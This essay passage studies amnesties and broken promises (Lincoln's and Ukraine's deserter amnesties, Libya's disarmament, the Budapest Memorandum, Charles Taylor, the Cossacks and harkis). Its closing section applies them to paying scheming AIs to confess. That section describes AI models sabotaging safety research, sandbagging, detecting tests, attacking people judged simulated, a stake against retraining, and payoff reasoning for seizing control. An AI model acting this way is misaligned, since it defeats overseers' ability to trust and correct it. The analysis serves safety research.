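Abraham Lincoln offered amnesty to deserters at least twice. In March 1863 he gave soldiers absent without leave until April 1 to return. Those who did would lose only their pay for the time they had missed. On March 11, 1865, he gave deserters 60 days to return, on the condition that they serve out their terms and make up the time they had missed. Those who refused would lose their rights as citizens.

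Lee surrendered about halfway through the 60 days, after which returning was much safer and the army had much less use for the men. The threat that deserters would lose their rights also turned out to be weaker than it looked, because Pennsylvania's highest court held in 1866 that this required a conviction by court-martial. A man who had ignored both of Lincoln's deadlines could therefore still hope to vote, unless the army found and tried him.

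Ukraine has had to forgive deserters while still at war. Prosecutors opened roughly 290,000 cases of desertion or absence without leave between January 2022 and September 2025. In August 2024 parliament allowed courts to release first-time offenders from liability if they returned and a commander agreed to take them. That November it added a quicker procedure with a deadline of January 1, 2025, which it moved to March 1 and then to August 30.

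Soldiers applied through a phone app, reported to the military police within a day, and went to a reserve unit that had to restore their pay within 72 hours. Requests reached 120 a day in February 2025, according to a defense ministry notice that delta7 (2026) reposted as *How to return to service after AWOL via the Army+ app*. February was the last full month before the March deadline, so soldiers may have hurried because they believed the deadline was final, though they could have returned on much the same terms that summer. About 29,000 had returned by August 2025, according to Ukraine's investigators.

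In June 2026 Ukraine opened another return period for absent soldiers. According to KP.UA's *В Україні завершилася програма спрощеного повернення із СЗЧ*, it covered soldiers whose absence the army had recorded by June 12, and it closed on September 20. The ministry announced it on June 13, so nobody could leave after the announcement and still qualify. Returning soldiers could choose their next unit, so without the cutoff, a soldier who disliked his commander could have left and returned to a different unit. But the 2025 program had also excluded recent absences, and a soldier who has seen several return periods may leave anyway, betting that the next cutoff will include him.

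Returns began slowly, and by June 23 soldiers had submitted 1,076 requests and the authorities had approved 354, according to 24 Канал's *Понад 350 військових після СЗЧ повернулися на службу* (2026). РБК-Україна's *Скільки військових повернулись зі СЗЧ та які бригади в цьому лідирують* reports that in October the ministry said thousands had returned, comparable to the strength of two or three brigades, but did not give an exact number.

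The 53rd Mechanized Brigade was among the five that took back the most soldiers. Its commander told Radio NV that it had been losing up to 380 a month in the spring and that new leadership had helped it keep people, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine's 53rd Brigade improves recruitment and AWOL returns* (2026). When losses are that high, an army gains little from forgiving deserters unless it also fixes what made them leave.

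### When a "last chance" is believed

In most of the bargains described so far, the counterpart fears that the offeror will treat it too harshly once it has given in. When an amnesty has a deadline, the offeror also has to convince people that it will turn latecomers away. People who have held out may doubt this, because the day after the amnesty closes, unpaid tax is still worth collecting and an army still needs soldiers.

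Better enforcement makes a deadline more believable, and fear is only part of the reason. A tax office with new computers or a list of Swiss bank clients can force the remaining evaders to pay, so it has less need to offer another amnesty. An extension makes the deadline less believable, because it suggests that the offeror hoped for more takers and still wants them. Some extensions have an innocent reason, such as a backlog of paperwork. Argentina's last extension was only for people who had already declared their funds, and an extension limited in this way harms credibility less than reopening the offer to everyone.

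Massachusetts barred participants in its 2024 tax amnesty from any further amnesty for ten years, according to COST's *2025 State Tax Amnesty Programs* (2025). This discourages people from using one amnesty after another. But it doesn't penalize people who stayed away, and it gives first-time evaders a reason to save their one chance for a bigger debt.

A deadline is more credible when the side making the offer does not control it. A cartel member that wants leniency has to hurry because a partner may confess first. A deadline is also more credible when the side making the offer would lose little by enforcing it. Ukraine could enforce its deadline of September 20, 2026 without turning anyone away. Soldiers who came back later could still perhaps avoid punishment, but they faced a longer wait for their pay and could no longer choose their unit.

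## Broken promises to people who surrendered or disarmed

Someone who extends the "final" deadline on an offer breaks their word in a way that benefits the other side. People who surrender or disarm fear that promises will be broken at their expense, and since 2011 they have often cited Libya as an example.

### Libya's bargain of 2003

In March 2003, as the United States was about to invade Iraq, two senior Libyans told British intelligence that they wanted to "clear the air" about their country's weapons. One was Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, a son of Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, and the other was Musa Kusa, the head of foreign intelligence. Libya had chemical weapons and had been trying to get a nuclear bomb since 1970. It wanted relief from American sanctions, which had deprived its oil industry of investment.

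According to Tobey (2017), in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*, President George W. Bush offered to let Libya rejoin "the community of nations" if it declared all its illegal weapons programs and let outsiders verify that it had dismantled them for good. Bush promised no further concessions.

According to *They Will Laugh at Us*, a history of the negotiations, the Libyans also asked for non-aggression pacts and other security guarantees. The Americans and British replied that Libya had to give up its weapons first. Gaddafi suspected a trap. The United States had just used Iraq's supposed weapons to justify a war, and he feared a Libyan confession might give it grounds for another.

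That October, American and British intelligence stopped the *BBC China*, a ship carrying parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges to Libya. They showed the Libyans the evidence privately instead of announcing it. Saif al-Islam later said this had convinced his father that the Americans and British were not looking for a pretext to attack. The seizure also made confessing less dangerous, because Libya gave little away by admitting what the other side could already prove. Over the next two months, the Libyans admitted more each time the Americans and British revealed more of what they knew.

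Gaddafi hesitated again in December, after American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, phoned him and said that Britain and the United States would respond positively to a clear statement. On December 19, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs.

Both sides then did most of what they had said they would. American and British teams removed Libya's centrifuges, uranium compounds and longer-range missiles. The United States lifted most of its sanctions and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. That June, Britain and Libya signed a joint letter in which each promised not to use force against the other's "territorial integrity or political independence." The United States had no plans for a similar agreement, as Nguyen (2006) reported in *UK Offers Libya Security Assurances*.

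In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and his troops advanced on the rebel city of Benghazi. The UN Security Council authorized force to protect civilians, and in March the United States, Britain, France and their allies began bombing. The air campaign lasted until rebels captured and killed Gaddafi in October.

*They Will Laugh at Us* concludes that both the United States and Britain reneged on the 2003 bargain. One objection is that nobody had promised to protect Gaddafi from a revolt. The Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, which draws on interviews with Libyan officials, reports that they sought a security guarantee and did not get one. It also reports that Gaddafi had feared the West would support an uprising after he disarmed, which is almost exactly what happened. He therefore accepted the bargain knowing that it did not cover this risk. He also broke the bargain himself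 by hiding several hundred mustard-gas munitions, which Libya's next government found.

This reply works better for the United States than for Britain, which had promised in writing not to use force. Britain could answer that the letter's wording echoed the UN Charter, under which the Security Council may authorize force. But the Council had authorized force to protect civilians, and the campaign helped overthrow a government. "Betrayal" seems too strong a word for the United States, which encouraged an expectation and then disappointed it, but it is more accurate for Britain.

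Barack Obama's advisers seem hardly to have considered the 2003 bargain with Libya. In the memoirs that describe the White House meetings, no senior official raises it. Obama recalls only that "a few younger staffers" worried that countries such as Iran might decide they needed nuclear weapons. Bush had kept the Libyan talks secret from most of his government so that opponents could not wreck them. This helped him reach the bargain, but it may also have left few officials who felt bound by it.

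A nuclear program probably would not have saved Gaddafi. *To Join or Not to Join the Nuclear Club* (Braut-Hegghammer and Perkovich, 2013) cites international inspectors who thought in late 2003 that Libya was three or four years from starting its enrichment plant. Libya also lacked the people to run one. But Saif al-Islam and the head of the program both said Libya had been about five years from a bomb, so they believed they had given up something valuable.

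### North Korea's use of the case

North Korea's foreign ministry described Libya's 2003 disarmament bargain as a trick "to disarm and then swallow it up by force," according to Daily NK's *The Libyan Model*. The Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya's Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On* recounts that in 2016 the country's state news agency cited Gaddafi and Saddam Hussein as rulers who were destroyed after giving up their nuclear programs.

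The Americans and British who made the bargain in 2003 probably had no such plan. They wanted other countries to copy the bargain, and different leaders were in office by 2011. But Bandow (2011) points out in *The End of Nonproliferation* that the effect was the same as if they had planned it.

Bush had hoped Libya's example would make disarmament attractive, but Vice President Mike Pence later used it as a threat. Before Donald Trump's planned 2018 summit with Kim Jong Un, Pence warned that North Korea could end like Gaddafi's Libya if Kim did not make a deal. The Arms Control Association's *'Libya Model' Upsets Summit Planning* describes North Korea's angry response, after which Trump briefly canceled the meeting.

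North Korea tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, before Gaddafi was killed in 2011, so his death cannot explain why it built them. But his death gave North Korea's leaders another reason to keep the weapons, and a convenient way to justify what they probably would have done anyway.

### Assurances to Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 of its long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine. Moscow kept the launch codes, but Ukraine physically held the warheads and wanted something in return for giving them up. In November 1994 its parliament voted to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on condition that the nuclear powers provide security guarantees in an international legal document, according to the Blinken OSA Archivum's *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum*.

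On December 5, 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum. They promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. They also promised to ask the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, to help if someone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons.

The Belfer Center's *Ukraine Illuminated* quotes two American negotiators on how they chose the wording. James Timbie said that Washington would not accept a legally binding document on Ukraine's security, so the signatories "reaffirm" commitments they had made elsewhere. Steven Pifer stressed that the memorandum gives "assurances," not "guarantees." In American diplomatic usage, a guarantee, unlike an assurance, implies a duty to defend the other country, as the United States has toward its NATO allies. The Ukrainian version of the memorandum uses a word that ordinarily means "guarantees."

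Russia betrayed Ukraine by seizing Crimea in 2014 and invading the rest of the country in 2022, which it had promised not to do. Vladimir Putin suggested in 2014 that Ukraine's revolution had created a new state with which Russia had signed nothing. If that argument were valid, any country could escape its promises to a neighbor once the neighbor's government fell.

The United States and Britain did not break the Budapest Memorandum. They never attacked Ukraine, and the weapons they have sent since 2022 go beyond what they had promised. But many Ukrainians had expected more, and it suited the American negotiators to sign a text that Ukraine's parliament could read as the guarantee it had asked for.

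Ukraine had also carried out its side of the deal first. Once the last warheads left in 1996, it had nothing left to withhold, though Russia still had to keep its promise every year. Russia delivered what it owed at the time, including fuel for Ukraine's power stations.

An American who helped negotiate the deal defends it in the American Foreign Service Association's *Should Ukraine Have Kept Nuclear Weapons?* The argument is that keeping the weapons would have been difficult and expensive, partly because Ukraine could not enrich its own uranium, and would have angered the Western governments whose help Ukraine needed. If so, Ukraine could have been right to accept even a promise it did not fully trust.

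### Charles Taylor's asylum in Nigeria

In August 2003 rebels were besieging Monrovia, Liberia's capital. President Charles Taylor agreed to resign and move to Nigeria, which offered him asylum with support from the United States and the African Union. A UN-backed court in neighboring Sierra Leone had already indicted him for arming rebels who murdered and mutilated civilians there. PBS (2003) reported that Nigeria's president, Olusegun Obasanjo, might face strong pressure to hand him over.

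Obasanjo resisted for more than two years. Human Rights Watch (2006) describes the asylum as a temporary measure to end the bloodshed and says Obasanjo had indicated he would respond to a request from an elected Liberian government. Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, who won Liberia's election, made that request in March 2006. The UN and the United States were also pressing Obasanjo, and he was about to visit Washington.

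On March 25 Obasanjo told Liberia that it was "free to take" Taylor, which let him avoid saying that Nigeria would hand over its guest. Two days later he told a journalist that Taylor had come of his own free will and was not under arrest, according to *Handing Taylor Over* (Power, 2006). Taylor then vanished from his villa. Nigerian officers caught him on March 29 trying to cross into Cameroon in a Range Rover, according to International Justice Monitor's *Charles Taylor Background*, and by that night he was in the court's custody. In 2012 the court sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

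Taylor could reasonably feel cheated, because he had given up a presidency for a refuge that lasted 31 months. But the court had never promised him anything, and Nigeria had kept the option of ending his asylum. Liberia got what it needed from the bargain, since he left and the war ended. Ending his asylum made it harder for mediators in later wars to persuade other rulers that exile was safe.

### The Cossacks and the harkis

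At the end of World War II, tens of thousands of Cossacks who had sided with Germany surrendered to the British in Austria, many with their families. At the Yalta conference in February 1945, Britain and the United States had agreed to return Soviet citizens to Stalin. They feared he might otherwise keep the Allied prisoners his army had freed from German camps (The Interpreter, *Lienz at 70*, 2015).

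On May 28 the British told some 2,000 Cossack officers they were going to a "conference" but delivered them to the Soviet secret police, according to Gateway to Russia's *How the Brits turned over the Cossacks who had fought for Hitler*. Soldiers then forced the others onto trucks and trains. Przystanek Historia's *Forgotten Yalta* describes people drowning themselves in the Drau river and women and children throwing themselves in front of the trucks.

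Estimates of how many people the British handed over in Austria range from just over 30,000 to about 50,000. The Soviet authorities executed some and sent most of the rest to labor camps, and there is no agreed figure for how many died.

The British had not promised the Cossacks asylum when they surrendered, and handing them over kept a promise to Stalin. But the British lied to the Cossack officers about the conference, because the officers would have resisted or run away if they had known the truth. The British also handed over some émigrés who had left Russia after its civil war and had never been Soviet citizens. The Yalta agreement did not cover these people, so the promise to Stalin could not excuse handing them over.

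The harkis were Algerians who fought for France against the National Liberation Front (FLN), which sought Algeria's independence. *The harkis' Algerian War*, a page on the French government site Chemins de mémoire, says 40,000 were still armed in March 1962, when France and the FLN signed the Évian accords. The accords promised that nobody would be punished for what they did before the ceasefire. France disarmed the harkis, and most of them went home. French ministers told army officers not to bring harkis to France outside an official program that took only a minority.

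Reprisals began that year and continued into 1963. Ageron, a French historian, writes that the new Algerian authorities were indifferent to the killers or even colluded with them. Estimates of the death toll range from about 10,000 to 150,000. The killings were scattered, nobody kept records, and both countries had political reasons to prefer one figure over another.

The FLN broke the promise in the accords. France's own promises are less definite. FARAC, a French veterans' federation that takes the harkis' side, says the harkis had trusted assurances from the highest levels of the state between 1955 and 1960. By 1962 French policy had changed from keeping Algeria to leaving it. France had recruited and disarmed these men, and it knew who would govern them next, so "betrayal" seems right even without a written promise. In 2021 President Emmanuel Macron asked the harkis for forgiveness.

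### Why the promises failed

Few of the people making offers in these cases set out to deceive. The clearest exception is Thomas Jesup, an American general fighting the Seminoles, a Native American people, in Florida. In 1837 he invited the Seminole leaders Osceola and Coacoochee to meet under a flag of truce to discuss the fate of Coacoochee's captured father. The Seminole Tribe of Florida's *Under a Flag of Truce* (2025) recounts that his soldiers surrounded them after greetings and handshakes. Osceola died in captivity a few months later.

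| Case | Deceit from the start | Change of government or policy | Pressure from a third party | Promise vaguer than the counterpart thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osceola | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cossacks | In the handover | No | Yes | No clear promise |
| Harkis | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ukraine | No evidence of it | Yes, in Russia | No | Yes, from the US and Britain |
| Charles Taylor | No | Yes, in Liberia | Yes | Partly |
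| Libya | No | Yes | No | Yes |

A party to a deal can protect itself against a dishonest government by demanding a hostage or payment in advance, but that does little good if an honest government makes the promise and later loses office. The promise then needs something that binds the next government, such as a court ruling. If an outside power can undo the bargain, its agreement matters more than the host government's. Taylor's asylum would have been much safer if the UN Security Council had suspended his prosecution, though the Council would have had to justify the suspension to his victims.

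Vagueness is harder to fix because it often makes agreement possible. The United States would not have signed a promise to defend Ukraine, and it refused to give Gaddafi a security guarantee. Insisting on explicit terms might have ended both sets of talks, but Ukraine and Libya would at least have learned what they were not getting. Libyan officials told the Wilson Center's interviewer in 2005 and 2006, well before the bombing, that they felt cheated because the bargain had brought so little investment.

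### Whether betrayal makes later counterparts hold out

A broken promise should first lead the next counterpart to demand better terms, and only later make agreement impossible. In the earlier example, holding out is worth −1.6 and being betrayed is worth −10. A counterpart that puts the chance of honest treatment at 0.7 will accept a reward of just over 2. If it then sees the offeror betray someone else and lowers its estimate to 0.5, it will want more than 6.8.

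Later bargains mostly fit this pattern. Coacoochee escaped from prison and went back to fighting, and the war lasted until 1842. The FARC fought on for decades after the Unión Patriótica killings before disarming under UN supervision. Companies kept applying for leniency after the Stolt-Nielsen case, in which a court eventually enforced the promise. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in 2015, four years after Gaddafi's death, but unlike Libya it kept some of its centrifuges running.

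The best statistical evidence concerns rulers who might go into exile. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Krcmaric 2018) compares leaders who had presided over atrocities with leaders who had not, before and after 1998. In October of that year, British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, at Spain's request. It was the first time a foreign country had arrested a former leader for international human rights crimes. Krcmaric's earlier paper, *The Price of Justice*, treats the arrest as an outside shock because other rulers' wars and politics had not caused it.

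Before 1998, leaders responsible for atrocities went into exile at almost the same rate as other leaders. Since then, they have been about one-sixth as likely as other leaders to do so. OpenGlobalRights' *Leaders, exile, and the dilemmas of international justice* contrasts rulers such as Idi Amin of Uganda, who retired abroad in the earlier period, with Gaddafi, who fought to the end.

Comparing the two groups rules out explanations that would affect all leaders equally, such as easier travel. It does not rule out the possibility that the end of the Cold War, a few years earlier, made the great powers less willing to shelter brutal former allies in particular. The study also measures a general loss of confidence in exile, which began before Nigeria gave up Taylor, so it does not isolate the effect of any one broken promise.

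The threat of prosecution may deter rulers from committing atrocities, but it may also lengthen civil wars, because a ruler with no safe exit has a reason to keep fighting. Krcmaric (2018) calls this a "justice dilemma" in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*. A government that reliably honors offers of exile creates a moral hazard, because it makes atrocities less risky for the next ruler.

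Some hosts can still make a believable offer of refuge. Bashar al-Assad stayed in power through more than 13 years of civil war in Syria, then fled to Moscow in December 2024 as rebels closed in on Damascus. Russia can ignore American pressure much more easily than Nigeria could, and it can veto any Security Council resolution that would force it to hand him over.

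## Where these cases fail as analogies for deals with AI systems

In June 2025, Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris published a proposal through Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, for making deals with "early schemers," scheming AIs that have at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. The developer would pay such an AI to demonstrate that it is misaligned (that its goals conflict with the ones its developers intended), stop sabotaging safety research, and report any security holes it knew about. Payment would go to a foundation whose job is to further the AI's interests.

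The proposal describes an imaginary AI model from 2028, CoCo-Q, that quietly sabotages research that might expose it. CoCo-Q never tries to seize power because it expects to fail, but its more capable successor, CoCo-R, succeeds in doing so. Stastny and his coauthors think a deal with CoCo-Q could have prevented CoCo-R's deployment.

The reasoning behind these deals depends on how little an early schemer can expect from holding out. Suppose an AI values control of the future at 100 and has a 1 percent chance of winning it alone. It also sees a 20 percent chance that a successor will take over, and a 10 percent chance that such a successor would share its goals. Holding out is then worth 1 + 2, or 3. If the AI would get nothing from a broken deal, it should accept an offer worth 5 when it thinks the developer is more than 60 percent likely to honor it. The proposal includes varying the training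 data between generations so that successive models are less likely to share goals. If this cut the 10 percent to 2 percent, holding out would be worth only 1.4, and the threshold for accepting would fall to 28 percent. The Viet Cong's defectors had similarly poor prospects, and a modest offer was enough for many of them.

The 2026 taxonomy that supplied the term "trust inflation" sorts the barriers to such deals into three groups. The two sides may have too little to gain from trading, the AI may doubt that the humans will pay, or the humans may doubt that the AI will perform. These problems make one another worse. If an AI would sell something for $90 and a developer would pay up to $100, they can agree as long as they trust each other. If each thinks the other is only 50% likely to keep its side of the deal, the AI wants $180 and the developer will pay at most $50, so they can't agree.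 If the AI's original price were $10, the same distrust would raise it to $20, and they could still agree.

### An offer that may be a test

A guerrilla can check a leaflet's promise against what happens to people he knows, but an AI has no such independent source of evidence. Its developer chooses its training data, writes many of its instructions and can erase its memory of a conversation. Developers also routinely place models in invented situations to see what they will do. Finnveden points out in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* that a model offered money for evidence of its misalignment may reasonably suspect that the offer is another experiment.

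Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute published findings on this in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In one test before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 percent of runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). This is only one test, and the model may have considered the possibility without believing it. But suspicion can also affect what a model does. In Anthropic's own audits, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. These audits are discussed in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

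Models sometimes wrongly suspect that a real situation is simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an incident in which an earlier model attacked real people during a security evaluation after concluding, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. A model could similarly dismiss a real offer of a deal as simulated.

If a developer makes nine fake offers for every real one and its models can't tell which are real, the models have no reason to put the chance of getting the reward above one in ten. In the first section's example, a counterpart who put the chance that low wanted a reward above 74. An army that uses a flag of truce for an ambush, as Jesup did with Osceola, is also harder to believe the next time it raises one. Finnveden therefore proposes that developers never fake offers of this kind, and Forethought's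 *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* would reserve special tags for statements that a company promises are true.

The taxonomy's outlook is more hopeful for models capable enough to do AI research. To be useful, such a model would need accurate knowledge of how people deceive AIs, which it could use to judge whether faking the evidence for an offer would cost the developer more than paying. But according to the taxonomy, today's models have no source of information that is safe from tampering. Researchers can implant plausible false beliefs by training a model on tens of thousands of invented documents, and larger models have been no harder to fool.

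Developers also control what a model remembers, so they could find out what it would accept, erase the conversation and start over with a lower offer. A prosecutor can follow up leads from a "queen for a day" interview but cannot make the suspect forget the interview and then hold it again. One remedy would be to tell every model, aligned or not, to negotiate as if it had something to confess, so that discussing terms would not reveal whether it did. A lawyer protects a client in a similar way by asking a prosecutor about immunity without naming the client.

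### No court and no safe place for money

A judge enforced Stolt-Nielsen's leniency agreement, though only after years. An AI has no such recourse, because it is not a legal person and so cannot sue or sign a contract. Forethought also notes that no law forbids defrauding an AI. The foundation in the 2025 proposal is partly a way around these obstacles, because its human trustees could make contracts on the AI's behalf.

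A reader of *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) objected that an AI would have good reason to doubt the fairness of human courts in a dispute with humans. Nardo now thinks the credibility of deals with AIs will depend mostly on particular people who are known to keep their promises. Lee's experience supports this, because he owed his safety to Grant and not to a court.

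Grant had other paroled soldiers to worry about, whereas a company that cheated a model and then shut it down would have nothing to fear from that model. The company would have more to lose if later models could learn of the betrayal from their training data, so a public record of kept promises may matter even more to AI companies than it did to prosecutors.

The AI might not be able to keep the money, either. The taxonomy says that people defend one another's property partly because they fear losing their own, and they may not feel threatened when an AI loses its property. It therefore favors payments that the AI can verify and that nobody can reverse. Human counterparts have wanted payment in advance for the same reason.

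### Which copy the deal binds

Hirohito could order his soldiers to lay down their weapons, but a company may run thousands of copies of an AI model at once, and none of them commands the others or remembers their conversations. Forethought considers it unclear whether the relevant individual is the trained model, one copy with a particular set of instructions, or a larger system of many copies.

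Redwood Research suggests training the AI on documents about the deal, or putting the AI's own summary of it at the start of later conversations. But a copy that reads the summary must decide whether it is genuine. It may also deny that another copy, working under very different instructions, could speak for it. Some FARC commanders, such as Iván Mordisco, similarly rejected the agreement their negotiators had made.

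How much this matters depends on what the developer wants to buy. The taxonomy distinguishes three kinds of purchase:

| Purchase | Copies that must comply | When the developer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of misalignment | One, in a single conversation | Usually at once |
| Honest work | Often many, over a longer period | Sometimes at once, sometimes years later |
| A promise not to seize power | Nearly all, whenever the stakes are high | Mostly later |

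The taxonomy tentatively ranks honest work as the most valuable thing a developer could get, if it could get it, and a promise not to seize power as less valuable because it is so hard to trust. Evidence is the easiest to buy because it is easier to check. Governments have paid guerrillas for rifles instead of loyalty for the same reason.

None of these deals would bind the AI's successor, which may have different goals. This does not matter much for CoCo-Q, because the developer wants evidence that would stop it from deploying the successor.

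### When the evidence is against the one confessing

A competition authority can forgive the first company to confess because it mainly wants to punish the others, whereas an AI that reveals hidden goals gives evidence mainly against itself. South Africa could promise not to use an amnesty applicant's disclosures in court, but a developer can hardly promise to ignore what it learns about a model's goals, since the purpose of the deal is to act on that knowledge.

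If an AI confesses, its developer will probably retrain or withdraw it. Peter Salib, a law professor quoted in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, thinks confession could be a bad deal for an AI even if the developer pays, because the AI would give up whatever it might have achieved by staying in use.

Whether payment can make up for this depends on the AI's goals. An AI that wants to reduce animal suffering could still benefit from a large donation after its developer has replaced it, much as a defector might accept death if his family were safe. An AI that cares about its own future would need something else. Forethought suggests that companies save the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every system they have deployed. A company could then restore the model later and compensate it.

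As Birkenfeld found, a reward need not include protection from punishment. A developer that wants AI systems to confess would have to tell them beforehand which consequences the reward protects them from, and admit that it may still retrain them.

### Motives an AI may not have

Hunger, fear and worry about their families led many Viet Cong to defect. An AI may have nothing resembling these motives, so a developer cannot count on misery being its main reason to accept a deal.

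Anyone offering a deal to an AI would have to discover what it wants. Redwood Research thinks a range of goals would be fairly cheap to satisfy, including an AI's own well-being, a cause such as animal welfare, or anything the AI wants only in limited amounts. One reader of the proposal suggested paying such an AI less than one that always wants more resources. That would save money, but it would also give every AI a reason to exaggerate how much it wants.

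Another reader proposed making failure as bad as possible for AIs that turn against their developers. A reply under the Redwood Research proposal called this "immoral and an extremely bad idea," and Finnveden also rejects threats. Threats may also work poorly, because an AI that confessed and was betrayed could face the same harsher penalty.

An AI has no family, which could make cooperation safer for it. Armed groups in Northern Ireland kidnapped relatives of the supergrasses, but an AI has no relatives to kidnap. However, family has also been one of the strongest reasons for human defectors to accept an offer, and an AI lacks that reason.

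### A counterpart that grows stronger

Guerrillas who disarm become weaker, so the main worry is whether the government will keep its promise. An AI that keeps working after a deal might gain new abilities or more access to the company's computers. It would then resemble the rising state in Fearon's example.

Paying an AI in advance reassures it but gives it less reason to keep its own promise. The AI in the earlier example accepted a payment of 5 when it had a 1 percent chance of winning control worth 100. If breaking the deal meant losing the payment, the AI would gain by breaking it once that chance rose above 5 percent. If the developer had already paid 3, the AI would have only 2 left to lose, and would gain by breaking the deal once the chance rose above 2 percent. Britain gave up similar leverage when it released paramilitary prisoners before the IRA had destroyed any weapons.

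Redwood Research would hold most of the payment until society is stable, so that the AI has a stake in humans remaining in control. The AI would then have to trust people for much longer. Paying in installments, as the developer verifies each piece of help, would spread the risk between the developer and the AI.

A reader of Nardo's proposal argued that a sufficiently advanced AI will always gain more by breaking a deal than by keeping it. Nardo replied that the offer is for systems like "Claude-5 or -6, not -100 or -1000," and Anthropic's models have since reached that range. Others doubt much time will pass between an AI that can make such a deal and one strong enough to ignore it. The taxonomy warns that if capabilities jump, a developer might go straight from a model it fully controls to one it cannot afford to pay.

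The safest things to ask of such a counterpart are those it cannot take back, like the tasks the British required of surrendered guerrillas in Malaya. Once a model has pointed out a security hole, it cannot make the developer forget it. The model could also do a month of honest work, which the developer would use to train a replacement. According to the taxonomy, the developer would have to offer more for this work, because the AI would know that it was making itself obsolete.

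### Advantages developers have over governments

A developer can make the same offer to a model hundreds of times, change only the reward, and compare the results. In one experiment, Transformer reports, Claude 3 Opus accepted more than 75 percent of the time when offered a deal to object openly to a task, but offering money for causes it chose had no more effect than offering to let it take its objection to an Anthropic employee. Chieu Hoi's planners never had evidence this clear about what persuaded defectors. The evidence is weaker if models suspect a test, because they may be responding to the experimenters rather than the reward.

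Developers can also check some disclosures immediately. A model might disclose that it has been "sandbagging," or deliberately performing below its ability. If it then does much better on a dangerous task without further training, that is good evidence that it was holding back. If it reports a hidden flaw in a computer program, developers can check whether the flaw exists. Other disclosures are harder to interpret. A model might reveal a coded phrase that makes other copies misbehave and say it was the signal for a revolt, when the model had only invented it to earn the reward. A bare statement that it had planned to seize power would be very weak evidence.

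Developers could keep records of conduct they cannot check now and wait for better tools. Redwood Research hopes that future methods of examining a model's internal workings will reveal whether it sabotaged its work or withheld useful ideas. South Africa's amnesty committee had nothing comparable. But the AI would have to believe that whoever judges it later will be fair, and a company judging its own deal would be much like the Turkish officials who will decide whether the PKK has complied. Later judgment also offers little to an AI that cares only about the near future.

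Developers may later be able to tell whether an AI secretly held back from sabotage, so they can offer to reward it for doing so. No government could have made that offer to a guerrilla who secretly decided to miss when he fired. A reader of the Redwood Research proposal suggested announcing that any AI found afterward to have passed up chances for sabotage will receive a generous reward. The AI would not have to confess or negotiate, so if the developer broke its word, the AI would lose only what it could have gained by sabotage. However, the developer would get no warning about its model from this kind of offer, so it cannot replace the deal with CoCo-Q.

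### Whether copies would race to confess

Copies of one model might not face the pressure that makes cartel members race to confess. If the copies share a goal in the outside world, a reward for confessing advances that goal equally whichever copy earns it, and retraining affects them all, so no copy loses anything by confessing second.

A developer could try to create a race by rewarding only the copy that comes forward, for instance with computing time to use as it likes. That would work only if each copy cared more about its own reward than about what happened to the others.

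Even without rivalry, silence may be hard to maintain across many conversations. If a model accepts a payment to confess in one conversation in a thousand, and the developer makes the offer a thousand times, the chance of at least one confession is about 63 percent. The cartel with ten potential informants was fragile for the same reason. But models sometimes produce strange outputs for no particular reason, so one confession in a thousand conversations needs corroboration even more than a supergrass's testimony did.

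A real race to confess is more plausible between different models, especially if one monitors another. Redwood Research compares the early schemer to someone who betrays a besieged city, and says a developer may need to pay only one or a few such traitors. Once one model has supplied convincing evidence, a second model's confession may be worth much less. But to start a race, the developer would have to convince each model that another might confess, which raises the problem of fake offers again.

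### Rewarding schemes and staged confessions

Critics say that paying schemers invites more scheming. Transformer imagines a developer offering $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, and a model that concludes it should scheme, "keep the receipts" and sell them. Some readers of the 2025 proposal compared it to negotiating with terrorists. The reply was that refusing to pay ransom discourages kidnappers from taking hostages, whereas the AI in the proposal is already misaligned and the developer is better off knowing.

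That answers the objection only for the present model. Developers want later models to read about kept promises so that they believe new offers, but those models also learn from the same record that scheming can be rewarded. A developer could copy the cutoff in Ukraine's 2026 offer to deserters and refuse to reward evidence of anything done after it announced the offer. But each new offer would make the cutoff less convincing, as with repeated tax amnesties.

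A model might also confess to things it never did. Aligned models, or models with no settled goals, could learn that a dramatic confession earns a reward, like prisoners who invent a cellmate's admission. A reader of the proposal on Redwood Research's site raised the subtler possibility that an early schemer could exaggerate the danger from its successor to get a better deal, and the developer might halt useful work for no reason. The proposal would reward only AIs that are really scheming and able to help. Another suggestion is to give a small reward for an admission and a larger one for evidence that would convince a skeptic. This is better than rewarding every confession equally, but the developer would still have to tell convincing evidence from a mere admission.

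### Unstable wants and limited authority

Present AI systems may not want anything for long enough to make a deal. In 2025 Nardo agreed with a reader that AI systems then were nothing like persistent agents whose intentions last for years. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, told Transformer that an AI doesn't need inner wants as long as it acts as though it can make deals. That is enough for a deal in which the AI makes a single checkable disclosure. It is much less reassuring when the AI must keep a promise through thousands of later tasks, because a change of instructions may also change what it appears to want.

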